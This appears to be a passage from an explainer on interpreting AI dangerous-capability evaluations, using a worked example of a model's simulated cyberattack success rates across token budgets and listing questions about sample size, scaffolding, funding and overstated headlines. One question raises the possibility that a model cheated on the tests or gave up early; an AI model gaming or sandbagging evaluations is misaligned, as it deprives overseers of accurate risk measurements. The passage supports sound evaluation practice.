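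### Two reports on the same model

Suppose two organisations test the same model on the same 20 simulated attacks, and its developer has promised to add stronger safeguards if the model's success rate reaches 50%. The first organisation runs each attack once and reports that the model "succeeds only 10% of the time and poses little cyber risk". An appendix gives a budget of 1 million tokens per run.

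The second runs each task five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and publishes these results:

| Token budget per run | Successful runs | Tasks solved at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12% | 2 of 20 |
| 5 million | 24% | 5 of 20 |
| 10 million | 33% | 7 of 20 |
| 25 million | 45% | 9 of 20 |
| 50 million | 54% | 11 of 20 |

The two reports' results for the model are consistent, with success rates of 10% and 12% at 1 million tokens. The first organisation was wrong to base a claim about risk on a result at one small budget. Even at that budget, two successes in 20 runs are consistent with a true success rate as high as 32%.

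The curve shows that most of the successes needed more than 1 million tokens. It was still rising at the end, with the last doubling of the budget adding 9 points, so the model might score above 54% with 100 million tokens.

The second organisation could still overstate its result by announcing that the model has crossed the 50% threshold. With only 20 tasks, most of which the model either nearly always solves or nearly always fails, the margin of error is about 22 points either way. A different set of similar tasks could easily have produced a score below 50%.

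Suppose the second organisation also developed its scaffold on five of the 20 tasks, and 20 of the 25 runs on those five succeeded. On the other 15 tasks, the agent succeeded in 34 of 75 runs, or 45%. The fairest summary is that the model can complete many of these attacks with a large budget, but its success rate on new ones could be above or below the 50% threshold. Given this evidence, the developer needs the safeguards if its policy requires them unless it is confident that the rate is below 50%, but not if the policy requires them only once the rate is proven to be above 50%.

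### Questions to ask of any report

Some questions are useful whatever the result:

- Which version of the model did the evaluators test, and when? A product name isn't enough, as the two Mythos checkpoints show.
- What did the model actually do, and how close is that to the harm in question? Answering questions about virology is much further from making a virus than completing the laboratory work is.
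- How many different tasks and how many runs lie behind the number, and how wide is its interval?
- What were the token budget, scaffold, tools and reasoning settings, and was the success rate still rising at the limit?
- What result would have led the evaluators to the opposite conclusion, and did they write this down before the test?
- Who paid for the work, and who could stop its publication? In the novice trial, two funders each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although they had no authority over the design.

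A low score or a null result calls for further questions:

- How large an effect could the study have missed? A trial with a 36% chance of detecting an effect can't rule it out.
- Did anyone read the failed runs to look for refusals, broken tools and agents that gave up early?
- Whom did the evaluators imitate, and could a real attacker have more skill, time or money?
- Has a stronger model come out since the test, or have people found better ways to use the same one?

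Other questions help to expose overstatement:

- How well do people do without the model? Hearing only that 69% of novices with AI managed to grow cells, a reader might be alarmed, but 55% managed it with the internet alone.
- What help did the agent receive? Network access, hints, feedback on wrong answers and a person who picks out the best attempt can all raise a score.
- Could the model have cheated or seen the answers in training, and did the evaluators tune the agent on the tasks they used to score it?
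- How many tests did the evaluators run, and did they publish all of them? If a model has no real effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.
- Which obstacles did the test remove? An undefended network or a fully stocked laboratory spares the attacker some of the hardest work.
- Does the headline claim more than the results? "Completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts" can easily become "can take over corporate networks".
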